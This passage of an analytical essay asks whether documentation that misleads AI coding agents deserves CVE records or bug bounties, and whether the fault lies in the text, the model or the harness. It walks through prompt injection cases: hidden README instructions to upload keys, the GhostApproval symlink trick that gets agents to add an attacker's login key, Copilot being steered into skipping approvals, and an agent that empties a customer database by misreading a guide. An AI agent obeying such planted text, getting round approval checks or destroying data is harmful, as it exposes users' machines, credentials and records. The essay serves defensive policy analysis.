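CWE-1427 is a poor choice for a misreading that only an agent would make. An agent that reads "start with an empty database" and empties the customer database has recognised the sentence as documentation but misunderstood what it refers to. It has not confused a stranger's order with its user's. CWE-1426 is better if the harness ran the deletion without an adequate check. CWE-250, which MITRE also calls "Excessive Agency", covers running with more privilege than the task requires, and an agent running tests hardly needed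 permission to delete customer records. The project gets no label because its maintainer made no mistake that CWE covers.

The main gap, then, is for documentation that directs its readers into danger. A new entry might be called "Insecure Instruction in Product Documentation" and read roughly as follows:

> The product's documentation tells readers, without explaining the danger, to take a step that exposes their systems to attack or to obtain software under a name that an attacker could register. A competent person who follows the documentation as written, or has an automated agent follow it, ends up with a less secure system. This entry does not cover documentation that is only incomplete, or that a competent person would follow safely.

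The second sentence requires a direct effect on security, to meet MITRE's objection to CWE-1059. The third excludes text that only agents misread, so that documentation does not become a weakness whenever a new model misunderstands it. It also excludes planted text that people cannot see on the formatted page, which CWE-1427 already covers on the agent's side. Planted text in plain view could qualify, whoever wrote it, if it would fool a competent person.

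A proposer could support the draft with the installation guide in which Red Hat told administrators to open up job submission, and with the names that Eriksen and Aikido found unregistered on npm. The Tomcat records would help less, because they involve an overstated protection and an unclear requirement rather than an unsafe instruction. The proposer would also be asked to list related weaknesses on the form, and the obvious one is CWE-1059. MITRE already regards CWE-1059 as a matter of quality, so the proposer would have to persuade it that the new entry is more than a narrower version of that type.

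## Whether the flaw lies in the text or in the agent

A CNA that accepts a report about misleading documentation has to decide whether the record will name the documented project, the agent that acted on the text, or both.

The case that the flaw lies only in the agent starts from the idea that documentation is data. A text editor can safely open a README full of destructive commands because it only displays them. The commands become dangerous when a program runs them on the user's machine. The agent vendor chose to connect strangers' text to a command line, so on this view the defect is in the vendor's product. A safe agent would use the information in a README without obeying instructions in it. In its notes on how CWE-1427 arises, MITRE similarly points to applications that do not distinguish between trusted and untrusted input.

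The argument that the flaw lies in the agent is most convincing for planted text. A user who asks an agent to install a library has not asked it to upload private keys, even if the README contains a hidden instruction to do so. An agent that follows that instruction might well follow a similar one in a web page or bug report, so cleaning up one README would leave the user nearly as exposed as before.

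### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

If the flaw lies in the agent, it could be in the model or the harness. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that it is almost never in the model. NVIDIA sorts the CVEs proposed for models into three groups: flaws in the surrounding software, supply chain problems such as tampered model files, and statistical behaviour such as memorising training data. It argues that only the first group should normally get a CVE.

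NVIDIA compares attacks on models with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends a website crafted queries and extracts its data one bit at a time. The database answers the queries as designed, and the website that passed them on is at fault. Likewise, a model that receives a hostile prompt processes it as usual, and the application is at fault for failing to control access or detect the attack.

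NVIDIA would ask two questions before giving a model a CVE:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the issue unique to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it, or does it only restate an attack that works on all models?

NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost all cases. Its one exception is a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because people can track the poisoned file as a distinct item.

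The comparison with databases offers limited reassurance because programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection but, as David C pointed out, have no equivalent defence for a language model. NVIDIA also overstates how alike models are. Shmueli's results with the same harness depended heavily on which Claude model it was running, and a user could respond by switching models. Still, readers would learn very little from a record if it included only the fact that a model sometimes obeys hostile text.

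NVIDIA's questions suit documentation fairly well, although NVIDIA was not writing about it. A guide that tells readers to turn off a certificate check fails at its job in a way that harms security. The fault is also in one line of one project, so an ID could help people find and fix it. Planted text resembles the poisoned model, since a tampered README in a particular release is just as easy to track. NVIDIA adds that supply chain checks often handle poisoned models better than CVEs do, and the same may be true of tampered READMEs.

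### The CVE Program's draft playbook

According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, AI and vulnerability specialists formed the CVE Program's AI Working Group in August 2024. The group surveyed its members on which AI cases they would give a CVE ID, and the CVE Board (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results" in January. By mid-2025, the group was writing a playbook for sorting reports and assigning IDs.

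On 1 October 2025, the CVE Board discussed a draft for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves, much as NVIDIA argues. Board members wanted precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

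The program does not appear to have published the playbook. Later that month, the CVE Board agreed to send the working group another problem, the growing number of low-quality vulnerability reports, some written with AI. The public forum on AI that the CVE Program (2026) held in July was about AI that finds vulnerabilities.

According to Keller, one of the group's early conclusions is that prompt injection should generally not qualify for a CVE if it merely gets past a detector, but can if it produces a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data. This account is second-hand, though it agrees with rule 4.1.6 on imperfect defences. By this standard, a hostile line in a README could still qualify if it exposed private files because the harness never checked where it was sending them.

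### What vendors have fixed

Vendors already assign CVEs for agents that hostile text can steer, and five of these records show where they locate the flaw.

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot could change a project's files without the user's approval, including the settings file `.vscode/settings.json`, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*. An attacker could place instructions in a source code file that led Copilot to edit those settings. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the edit put Copilot into "YOLO mode", in which it no longer asks before acting, and the attacker could then take over the developer's machine. Microsoft issued a patch and classified the flaw as ordinary command injection in the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-53773*.

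GitLab, which hosts code and project discussions, has published two such records. CIRCL lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion that only some users may see. CVE-2026-96893, from October 2026, describes a flaw that let a logged-in user insert content into an AI agent's instructions and possibly run commands that GitLab would attribute to somebody else. GitLab traced the second flaw to how its software assembled the conversation for the model, a task the harness performs.

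Anthropic's Claude Code had approved all of huggingface.co, a site where anyone can upload models, so its web tool could fetch any page there without asking. CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that the site counts fetches of certain files as downloads. An attacker who could get text into Claude Code's context could tell it which of the attacker's files to fetch, and then read the user's data from the pattern of download counts. According to GitLab's copy of Anthropic's advisory, the security company Novee reported the problem through HackerOne.

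INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) describes a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. When the agent ran unattended on a build server, a hostile settings file, `.gemini/.env`, could run commands on the host machine before the sandbox started. The attack did not depend on influencing the model's output, so it is weak evidence about documentation. Google's advisory also covers an attack that did use prose. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* describes how text in a GitHub issue led Gemini to read saved credentials and send them to the attacker, who could eventually have changed Gemini CLI's own code.

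| Record | What the text could reach | What the vendor changed | Model or harness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773, GitHub Copilot | The project's settings, and through them the developer's machine | Microsoft patched Copilot and Visual Studio | Harness, since the flaw was an edit without approval |
| CVE-2024-3303, GitLab | The contents of a private issue | GitLab released versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 | Unclear, but the fix came as a GitLab update |
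| CVE-2026-96893, GitLab | Commands attributed to other users | GitLab released versions 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2 | Harness |
| CVE-2026-54316, Claude Code | Files, environment variables and command output | Anthropic fixed the overly broad website approval in version 2.1.163 | Harness |
| CVE-2026-12537, Gemini CLI | The host machine, outside the sandbox | Google fixed folder trust in unattended runs and enforced the list of permitted tools in "yolo" mode | Harness |

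OffSeq's *Gemini CLI Vulnerability Could Have Led to Code Execution, Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes Google's two changes. In the remedy section of the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), Google also tells users to follow its guide on trust, so part of the fix is documentation.

Anthropic's record is the clearest example of what these vendors count as the flaw. It identifies the website approval as the vulnerability and mentions the attacker's ability to add untrusted text only as a condition for exploiting it. None of the record's three CWE labels is the one for prompt injection. Anthropic in effect assumed that hostile text would sometimes mislead the agent and limited what such text could do next.

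Other products have had flaws similar to Copilot's. CIRCL lists one in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a crafted prompt could make the model pass on a setting that skipped the request for human consent. In another, in MoviePilot, hostile text on a web page could instruct the model to mark a dangerous command as already confirmed. In all three, the harness let the model change or answer a check that was supposed to restrain it, so no README maintainer could have fixed the flaw.

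Vendors' policies affect which flaws get a record, so these records do not prove that models are never at fault. OpenAI (2025), for example, generally assigns CVE IDs for software it distributes, such as Codex, but not for problems on its own servers. It also excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. If OpenAI retrained a model to resist misleading text in setup guides, the change would probably not get a CVE record.

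### GhostApproval

Six vendors had to respond to the same attack in 2026, and they disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a hostile repository containing a file called `project_settings.json`. The file is a symbolic link, so anything written to it goes instead to the list of keys that can log in to the developer's machine. The README contains an instruction to add a line to the settings file, and that line is the attacker's key. If a developer tells an agent to follow the README, the agent writes the key into the login list and the attacker can log in without a password.

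The agents failed in different ways. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote to the file, then offered to undo the change. Augment did not request approval. Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Claude Code requested approval but showed the link's harmless name instead of the file that would change. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning had correctly identified the settings file as a different configuration file, but the harness displayed only "Make this edit to project_settings.json?"

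Wiz reported the problem to the vendors in February and March, and published in July:

- Google, Amazon and Cursor fixed it. Amazon and Cursor assigned CVE-2026-12958 and CVE-2026-50549, and Google was still considering whether to assign an ID.
- Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not released a fix.
- Anthropic closed the report after a day as outside its "threat model", the set of attacks it aims to defend against. It reasoned that the user had confirmed trust in the folder and then approved the edit.

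Wiz noticed that later versions of Claude Code follow the link and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Anthropic replied that it had added the warning after an internal review, in version 2.1.32, which shipped nine days before Wiz's report. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because Wiz lists a later version of Claude Code, 2.1.42. Perhaps the warning in 2.1.32 did not cover the case Wiz tested.

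Wiz also wrote that a majority of the vendors had treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of the six had done so by publication. In the replies Wiz published, no vendor blamed the README. The attacker wrote it, so there was nobody to ask for a correction, and an agent that shows the real destination is protected against every README that uses this trick.

A developer who opened the settings file in an editor and pasted in the README's line would also have changed the login list, although seeing the other keys in the file might have revealed the trick. So a flaw can lie in the agent even when the text would fool some people.

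### Whether trusting a folder means accepting its contents

Anthropic's reply to Wiz is somewhat persuasive. A developer who runs a stranger's build script has always let the stranger's code run, and nobody files a CVE against the command line for executing it. If Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder and the user agrees, Anthropic can say that the user has made the same choice.

But the user has to know what the choice involves, and Anthropic has accepted this before. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 @anthropic-ai/claude-code* (2025) reproduces a high-severity advisory about the question "Do you trust the files in this folder?" The wording did not make clear that answering yes would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without asking again. Anthropic treated this as a security flaw and fixed it by rewriting the warning. The case does not settle how to treat misleading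 READMEs, because this text was part of the program and its readers were people. But it makes it harder to argue that users have accepted a risk that the prompt concealed.

It also matters whether a flaw takes effect before the user agrees to trust a project. Action1's *CVE-2026-21852* covers two Claude Code flaws involving project startup and trust checks. One of them, CVE-2025-59536, let a repository run commands before the user had answered the trust question. Anthropic patched both, so it takes responsibility for what happens before the user agrees. Unattended runs are even harder to defend on grounds of consent, because nobody is there to agree. Google had to correct how Gemini CLI handled trust in such runs.

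The reply also proves less than a vendor might want. Anthropic treats a leak as a vulnerability in its record for the huggingface.co flaw, even though the attack needs hostile text in a session. The user may have started that session in a trusted folder, so trusting a folder evidently does not mean accepting everything that text in it can do.

If the user really has accepted the project's contents, the agent did what the user wanted, and the problem probably lies in the contents. A hostile project still wouldn't get a CVE record, because rule 4.1.7 keeps deliberately malicious code off the list. But if an honest project's guide contains a dangerous mistake, this reasoning suggests that the maintainer is responsible. A vendor that relies on the user's trust to defend its agent is therefore making part of the case for a CVE record against the documentation.

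### The case against the text

The argument that documentation is only data also assumes that agents can read it safely. No agent reliably separates instructions from data, and the records above suggest that vendors do not expect to build one that does soon. Instead, they limit what the agent can do after reading. Those limits are worth having, but if a maintainer publishes a dangerous command today, agents may well run it.

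A setup guide is more than data once a user asks an agent to follow it, because the request gives the guide's steps some of the user's authority. An agent that treated every command in the guide as information and ran none of them would be safe, but it couldn't complete the setup. The user's request clearly authorizes the agent to install a package the guide names or change a setting as it instructs, but not to upload private keys.

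The argument that the agent is at fault weakens when the maintainer has made a mistake. If a guide recommends turning off a certificate check, an agent vendor can add a warning, and some agents may refuse the step. But people who follow the guide will still turn off the check, and so will agents from vendors that have not added the warning. The maintainer can correct the guide for all of them by changing one line.

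Claimable references are similar. An agent could check whether a package exists before installing it, but the check passes as soon as an attacker registers the name. A well-meaning stranger can register the name first, as Eriksen did with `react-codeshift`, but only if they find it in time. Only the maintainer can stop the guide from sending readers to a name the project does not control.

CVE-2026-75130, published in August 2026 and listed by CIRCL, concerns Context7, which supplies coding agents with documentation for software libraries. Attackers could place malicious instructions in Context7's "Custom AI Instructions" feature. An agent that made a routine request for documentation then received those instructions too, and could leak credentials or delete files. VulnCheck, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for the record, filed it against Context7 rather than against the agents that followed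 the instructions. VulnCheck classified the flaw as CWE-1427, which fits awkwardly because the misled model is part of someone else's product.

Context7 is still software, and its flaw was passing on instructions without sanitizing them, whereas a README has no processing step where that could be fixed. But the case shows that a CNA will sometimes hold the supplier of text responsible for what other companies' agents do with it, at least when the supplier has a practical way to stop the attack.

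The counter-argument fails when only an agent would misread the text. A maintainer could, and probably should, rewrite "start with an empty database" to specify which database. But the agent emptied the customer database because it guessed at something it could have checked. The maintainer cannot fix that, and the agent will guess again in other projects.

### One record for the text or one for each agent

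Rule 4.2.14 of the CVE Program comes closest to deciding between text and agent. It applies when one product is vulnerable because it uses "the functionality or specification of another Product". The result depends on whether a secure way of using that functionality or specification exists:

- If it does, the CNA must assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation.
- If it does not, the CNA must assign a single ID.
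- If the CNA is unsure, it should assign different IDs to the known vulnerable implementations.

GhostApproval is a straightforward example. Symbolic links are part of the operating system, and an agent can use them securely by finding a link's real destination before asking for approval. Each agent that failed to do this therefore needs its own ID, and Amazon and Cursor assigned separate ones. The rule alone would not force a record on Anthropic, because it applies only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists.

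The rule fits documentation less naturally, since a README is not obviously functionality or a specification. A setup guide does resemble a specification, because it lists the steps the agent should perform. If a CNA accepts that resemblance, the result under the rule depends on the kind of text.

Each agent that obeys a hidden order in a README to upload keys should get its own CVE ID, because an agent can ignore the order and still use the README securely. Someone might object that no language model is guaranteed to ignore such an order, so there is no secure way to use the README and a single ID should cover every agent. But that ID would describe a property of language models in general, and NVIDIA rightly considers such records useless. A CNA that finds the objection merely plausible should still assign IDs to the agents.

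No reader can securely follow an instruction to turn off a certificate check. An agent that refuses is safe, but only because it doesn't follow the instruction. The rule therefore points to a single ID, which should sensibly name the project whose guide contains the instruction. The same applies to an installation command that names an attacker's package, and to visible planted text if a competent person would obey it.

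The instruction "start with an empty database" can clearly be followed securely, because competent developers follow the guide without harm. Any vulnerability ID would belong to the agents that misread the instruction, if the misreading met the definition of a vulnerability at all.

The human-reader test and rule 4.2.14 thus largely agree. If a competent person can use the text safely, a secure way to use it exists and the agent is the product to name. This helps CNAs, because judging how a developer would read a guide is easier than deciding whether a language model could ever be safe. Trojan Source is a reason not to rely on the test too heavily, though, because the record named Unicode even though compilers and code editors found safe ways to handle the characters.

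### When both have a flaw

The text and the agent can both be at fault in the same incident. Suppose the setup guide for a small email library called Larkmail includes the instruction to run `npx larkmail-init`, which downloads a package from npm and runs it in one step. Larkmail's maintainer meant to publish `larkmail-init` but never did, and an attacker has since registered the name.

A developer asks an agent to set up Larkmail, having told it to ask before running any new program from the internet. But the harness checks only the first word of each command against its list of approved commands, and the developer once approved `npx` for a different, harmless package. The agent runs the attacker's package without asking, and the package steals the developer's keys.

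To see whether there are two vulnerabilities, a CNA can imagine fixing one at a time:

1. The maintainer corrects the guide and the vendor does nothing. Larkmail's new readers are safe, but the agent will still run any other `npx` command without asking, in every project.
2. The vendor makes the harness check the whole command and the maintainer does nothing. The agent now asks before running `npx larkmail-init`. The developer sees the same command in the official guide and quite possibly approves it. Developers who work without an agent are no safer than before.

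The two flaws are independently fixable, so rule 4.2.11 recommends separate IDs. One record, under CWE-829, would name Larkmail and give the dates when the guide contained the command. The other would name the agent and its affected versions, perhaps under CWE-183 (permissive list of allowed inputs), one of the labels on Anthropic's huggingface.co record. Rule 4.1.10, which covers conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination, does not apply because either flaw can harm somebody without the other.

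A CNA that is unsure whether the flaws are independently fixable should assign a single ID under rule 4.2.12. It could still warn both groups of users, because one record may name several products.

Small differences in the facts can change where the flaw lies. If the harness had properly asked the developer to approve the command and the developer had done so, only the guide would be flawed. If the guide had been correct and a hidden comment had supplied the command, the missed approval would be the agent's flaw, and Larkmail would need a record only if its CNA chose to treat the tampering as a supply chain compromise. With two IDs, Larkmail's maintainer and the agent vendor each decide about their own product, and neither can settle the matter by blaming the other.

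## What bug bounty programs accept and refuse

A reward for reporting both Larkmail's guide and the agent's weak approval check depends on a company's bounty scope, not on the CVE rules. The scope can exclude real flaws and include harms that are not vulnerabilities.

Anthropic, for example, does not pay for denial-of-service attacks, although CNAs routinely assign IDs for the flaws behind them. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse and safety problems "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give a reason for wanting such reports. Unlike a vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, an abuse risk is often inherent in a feature the company wants to keep and has to build protections around.

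Anthropic, GitHub and Google also paid bounties without assigning CVE IDs after the researcher Aonan Guan showed how prompt injection could steal keys and access tokens through three AI tools that work with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory either, so people on older versions had no warning. Under GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, a bounty report may lead to a CVE ID only if it concerns Enterprise Server, which customers run themselves.

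### What an injection has to achieve

Companies generally require a report to show damage, not just odd output. GitHub rewards a report that untrusted text influenced its agent, Copilot, only if the report shows a concrete result, such as data leaking from another repository or an action that skipped a required confirmation. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes prompt injection that affects only the attacker, and Microsoft applies the same exclusion to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

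Google presumably refuses to pay for a prompt injection itself but will pay for what it achieves. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injection is out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of injections that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs complaints about a model's content to the in-product feedback button, which records the model version and the context.

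The payout also depends on the type of damage. For a critical flaw, Microsoft pays up to $30,000 if the attacker can inject code, $12,000 if information leaks and $8,000 for "inference manipulation". The bounty for reporting a planted sentence that leads Copilot to run code could therefore be nearly four times the bounty for one that only distorts Copilot's answers.

Only OpenAI sets a minimum success rate. The attacker's text must hijack the victim's agent at least half the time, and the agent must then do something harmful or leak sensitive data. The READMEs that Kao and colleagues planted would easily have met that rate against the old Anthropic agent the team tested. Most of the attacks that Trajectory Labs ran against GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen short of it, although an individual scenario could have worked in half its runs.

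The reproducibility threshold helps the staff who test reports, but it is a poor measure of danger. A line in a popular README could cause agents to leak many keys even if it fools only one agent in five.

Anthropic does not mention prompt injection in its terms, so researchers have to infer its position from what it excludes and how it has acted. It excludes social engineering, dependency hijacking and problems with model responses, including jailbreaks and hallucinations. But TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic now treats data theft through prompt injection as reportable. The article describes how Johann Rehberger tricked Claude into uploading private data to Rehberger's own Anthropic account.

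### Flaws the company already knows about

A company can also decline to pay because it already knows about a flaw. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding agent, that started from documentation. Instructions hidden in a how-to blog post led the agent to steal credentials and code through its browser tool. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted in November 2025 that Google listed data theft and code execution through injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, which made them ineligible for rewards.

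Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* adds that Google began publishing these issues only after researchers had started reporting them, within about a week of the product's release. AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) includes an account from another researcher, who got the same answer from Google but thought the listed issue differed somewhat from the one they had reported.

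A company can reasonably decline to pay repeatedly for the same flaw. Anthropic likewise warns that it will probably close reports about bypassing Claude Code's command approval as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. But calling a flaw a "known issue" only reflects the company's plans and doesn't make users safer, so a CNA would have no reason to refuse a CVE ID on that ground. Google later fixed the GhostApproval flaw in Antigravity, so its 2025 list of known issues may no longer be a reliable guide to what it would do.

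The table compares the main terms. "Third-party text" means text such as a stranger's README that carries the attack.

| Program and date of terms | Prompt injection | Impact required | Success rate | Third-party text | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program, October 2025 | Not in itself | A harmful action or data theft | None announced | Accepted as a route of attack | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
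| Microsoft Copilot, 7 April 2026 | Only if it affects someone besides the attacker | Moderate severity or higher | None, but the flaw must be reproducible | Accepted if the impact on Copilot qualifies | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, 25 March 2026 | Yes | A harmful action or a leak of sensitive data | At least 50% | Explicitly accepted | No figure announced |
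| Anthropic, 7 May 2026 | Not mentioned | A working proof of concept | None, but the flaw must be reproducible | Not mentioned | No maximum stated |
| GitHub Copilot, undated, with rewards from 27 July 2026 | Only with a concrete security impact | For example, a leak between repositories or a skipped confirmation | None, but the proof of concept must work | Accepted as a route of attack | $10,000, or $30,000 and up for invited researchers |

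The Google maximum comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, and GitHub (2026) announced the GitHub amounts. Microsoft's terms cover its general assistant, not a coding agent. GitHub's terms cover Copilot's command-line tool and coding agent, but GitHub sends reports about the Visual Studio Code chat extension to Microsoft.

### When the document itself is at fault

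Bug bounty programs may pay for an attack delivered through a README, but they rarely pay for a fault in the README itself. Under GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, users are responsible for the contents of their repositories, and researchers are told to report flaws there to the owner. GitHub also treats cloning a repository, meaning downloading a copy, as a decision to trust its code. It lists prompt injection through content that users chose to give an AI tool among the risks they accept.

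Companies also pay little for reports of faults in their own documentation. Anthropic may give $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk, the same amount it paid Guan. GitHub sends branded merchandise to researchers whose reports lead to a documentation fix but have no significant security impact. Microsoft treats Copilot's documentation and samples as out of scope. These terms suit a missing caveat better than a dangerous command, because fixing the command could protect every reader.

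### HackerOne, Bugcrowd and 0DIN

Companies that host bounty programs also publish severity guidance, which ranks prompt injection higher than the individual scopes might suggest. HackerOne puts high-impact prompt injection in the critical tier of its example criteria, with a suggested payment of $7,000. That tier also includes poisoning a source that an assistant retrieves information from, so that every user gets malicious or misleading content. Poisoning a documentation service such as Context7 would nearly fit that description. Bugcrowd, a rival host, gave prompt injection a default rating of P1, the most severe of its five levels, when it added language-model flaws to its Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy in late 2023. But these ratings are only starting points, and each client decides what is in scope.

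Mozilla's 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' AI products. It first accepted jailbreaks, and in March 2026 it announced that it would also accept prompt injections that lead agents to leak data, change files or run commands (Eddings, 2026, *0DIN Expands*). 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $1,000 to $5,000 for unauthorised reading, $2,500 to $7,500 for unauthorised writing and $5,000 to $15,000 for running commands.

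0DIN also considers how much the victim has to do. Eddings rates an attack high if it needs no action from the victim and medium if the victim only does something routine, such as opening a file. If the attacker has to persuade the victim to take a particular step, the rating drops to low. An attack that requires the victim to paste in a prompt earns nothing.

Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration for 0DIN would probably rate medium on this scale, because asking an agent to set up a project is routine. It might drop to low if the attacker first had to persuade the developer to download that project. It might not qualify at all, because they attacked Claude Code, which is not among the eight apps on 0DIN's scope page. Eddings, however, had written of 29 products from companies including Anthropic.

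### How programs treated dependency confusion

In 2021, bounty programs dealt with dependency confusion, a problem similar to claimable references. Many companies keep private packages on an internal server. Some installers check both that server and a public registry such as npm, then take whichever copy has the higher version number. Alex Birsan, the security researcher who named the attack, found the names of private packages in files that companies had exposed. He published his own packages under those names on public registries, with high version numbers. Machines inside the companies installed his packages, which reported back to him.

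It was doubtful whether dependency confusion counted as a vulnerability, because the installers worked as their makers intended and the companies' own code could be sound. Microsoft still paid Birsan $40,000 for reporting it, and Apple, PayPal and Shopify paid him $30,000 each.

Only some of the findings received CVE records. Microsoft assigned CVE-2021-24105 but said the remedy was to reconfigure installation tools, not to correct the package repositories. The Python installer pip already had a record for similar behaviour, CVE-2018-20225, which is disputed on the grounds that the behaviour is intended and users are responsible for using the relevant option safely. A badly configured build machine inside Apple or PayPal is not a product that anyone else installs, so a CVE record would have had no product to name.

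Some companies still don't pay for this kind of flaw. Anthropic excludes dependency hijacking, and Microsoft's Copilot program excludes subdomain takeovers, in which an attacker claims an abandoned part of a company's web address. However, ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft will pay for any critical flaw affecting its online services, even in open-source code, if no other bounty covers it.

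Birsan's best argument was that his code had run inside the companies he reported to. A researcher who finds an unregistered package name in a volunteer's README has no such proof, because the README's install command runs on strangers' machines. It is much easier to get the report accepted if a large company's own build system runs that command.

### Deceiving an employee or injecting a command

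Most bounty programs refuse to pay for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker access. Anthropic excludes it, including phishing. GitHub seldom pays for code execution in npm's command-line tool if the attack needs social engineering or unlikely user interaction. If persuading an agent to upload private keys counted as social engineering, the exclusion would cover nearly all text planted to mislead agents.

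Misleading an AI agent does resemble deceiving a person. Embrace The Red found that many models, including Gemini 3 and Claude, refused a blunt instruction to download and run a remote script, and that it took a few tricks to change the result. A database, by contrast, runs an injected command without any persuasion. The lines that Kao and colleagues planted worked much as a fake invoice does on an accounts clerk.

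But the reasons for excluding social engineering mostly do not apply to agents. One reason is to protect staff from strangers practising phishing on them, but a researcher can attack an agent on a private machine without deceiving anyone. Another is that training cannot fully fix the problem, because some employees will still make mistakes and new ones will arrive. An agent vendor can change the harness once for every user. After Anthropic narrowed the website approval behind the huggingface.co flaw, an attacker could not have reopened that route by writing more persuasive text.

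An agent therefore goes wrong much as an employee does, but its maker can limit the damage as the maker of a database can. That ought to matter more to a bounty program than how the agent fails. Microsoft (2023) classified AI flaws in a similar way. It describes attacks as commands that make a model deviate from its intended behaviour, and bases severity on how the product uses the manipulated response. The comparison with command injection is still imperfect, for the reason David C gave.

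The exclusion still makes sense when the attacker deceives the user instead of the agent. GitHub does not pay if Copilot accurately describes a change and the user accepts it. But in GhostApproval, some agents showed users the wrong file, which looks more like a flaw in the product than a mistake by the user.

### Five reports and where they would go

The table predicts the result of submitting one report of each kind. Every company reserves some discretion, so an actual decision could differ.

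| Report | Who might pay | Who would probably close it or send it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile project: a setup script sends the user's passwords to its author | 0DIN, for an agent on its list. OpenAI, if the attack works at least half the time. | GitHub would treat it as the user's decision to trust the project, and would want an abuse report about the repository. |
| Planted text: a stranger's "sync your settings" step uploads private files | OpenAI and 0DIN, on the same conditions. GitHub, if Copilot skipped a required confirmation or leaked another repository's data. Probably Anthropic, as data theft. | Google, if it still lists the problem as a known issue. |
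| Wrong instruction: a guide turns off a certificate check | Anthropic, perhaps $100, if the guide is its own and it adds a warning. | Microsoft excludes its Copilot documentation. Reports about an independent project go to its maintainer. |
| Claimable reference: an install command names an unregistered package | Microsoft, if the flaw critically affects one of its online services. | Anthropic excludes dependency hijacking. Otherwise the report goes to the maintainer. |
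| Agent-only misreading: an agent empties the customer database | Possibly OpenAI, which accepts other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. | Anthropic would probably call it a problem with the model's responses. 0DIN requires a prompt injection. |

The results are almost the reverse of those under the CVE rules. Wrong instructions and claimable references probably qualify for a CVE ID, but bounty programs are unlikely to pay for them. Planted text is the easiest to get a bounty for, but a CNA may decline to treat it as a vulnerability. Documentation that only agents misread is the least likely to qualify for an ID, but OpenAI might pay for it because its safety program does not require a vulnerability.

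None of these programs would normally accept an honest mistake in a volunteer project's guide. The maintainer has no money for bounties, the agent did what its user asked, and no attacker wrote the text. GitHub directs reports about open-source projects to the address in each repository's `SECURITY.md` file, and the reporter may receive only thanks. Google ran a bounty program for its own open-source software, but Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the program stopped taking product vulnerability reports after a surge of invalid, AI-generated ones.

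Bug bounty programs also don't cover an unregistered package name in a volunteer's README, unless it exposes a company that runs such a program. They don't cover a dangerous command that the user approved after the agent described it accurately, either. OpenAI's terms exclude prompt injections that rarely work, though another vendor might accept one if the researcher can reproduce it.

These terms give researchers a reason to report only half of a problem like Larkmail's. Reporting the agent's missed approval might earn a reward from the vendor, but reporting the bad command in the guide would earn nothing. A researcher working for bounties could reasonably stop after reporting the agent, and Larkmail's guide would still direct people to the attacker's package.

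## Whether a record could be reproduced, scored and used

Someone who reports Larkmail's guide without expecting a reward still has to persuade a CNA that a public record would be worth having. The CNA's staff could object that an agent's behaviour varies too much to verify, that scorers would disagree about severity, that accepting one such report would invite thousands more, and that no scanner or administrator could act on the record.

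### Results that vary from run to run

The faulty archive library writes outside the chosen folder every time it unpacks the malicious archive, so anyone can check the report quickly. An agent that reads the same README twice may obey a planted instruction only one of those times. A single demonstration therefore shows that an attack can work but not how often, and a CNA learns very little from one failed attempt to reproduce it.

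Reporters can deal with this by repeating the test and giving the count. Suppose a planted line succeeds in 17 of 20 runs. The observed rate is 85%, but with so few runs the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out how much:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

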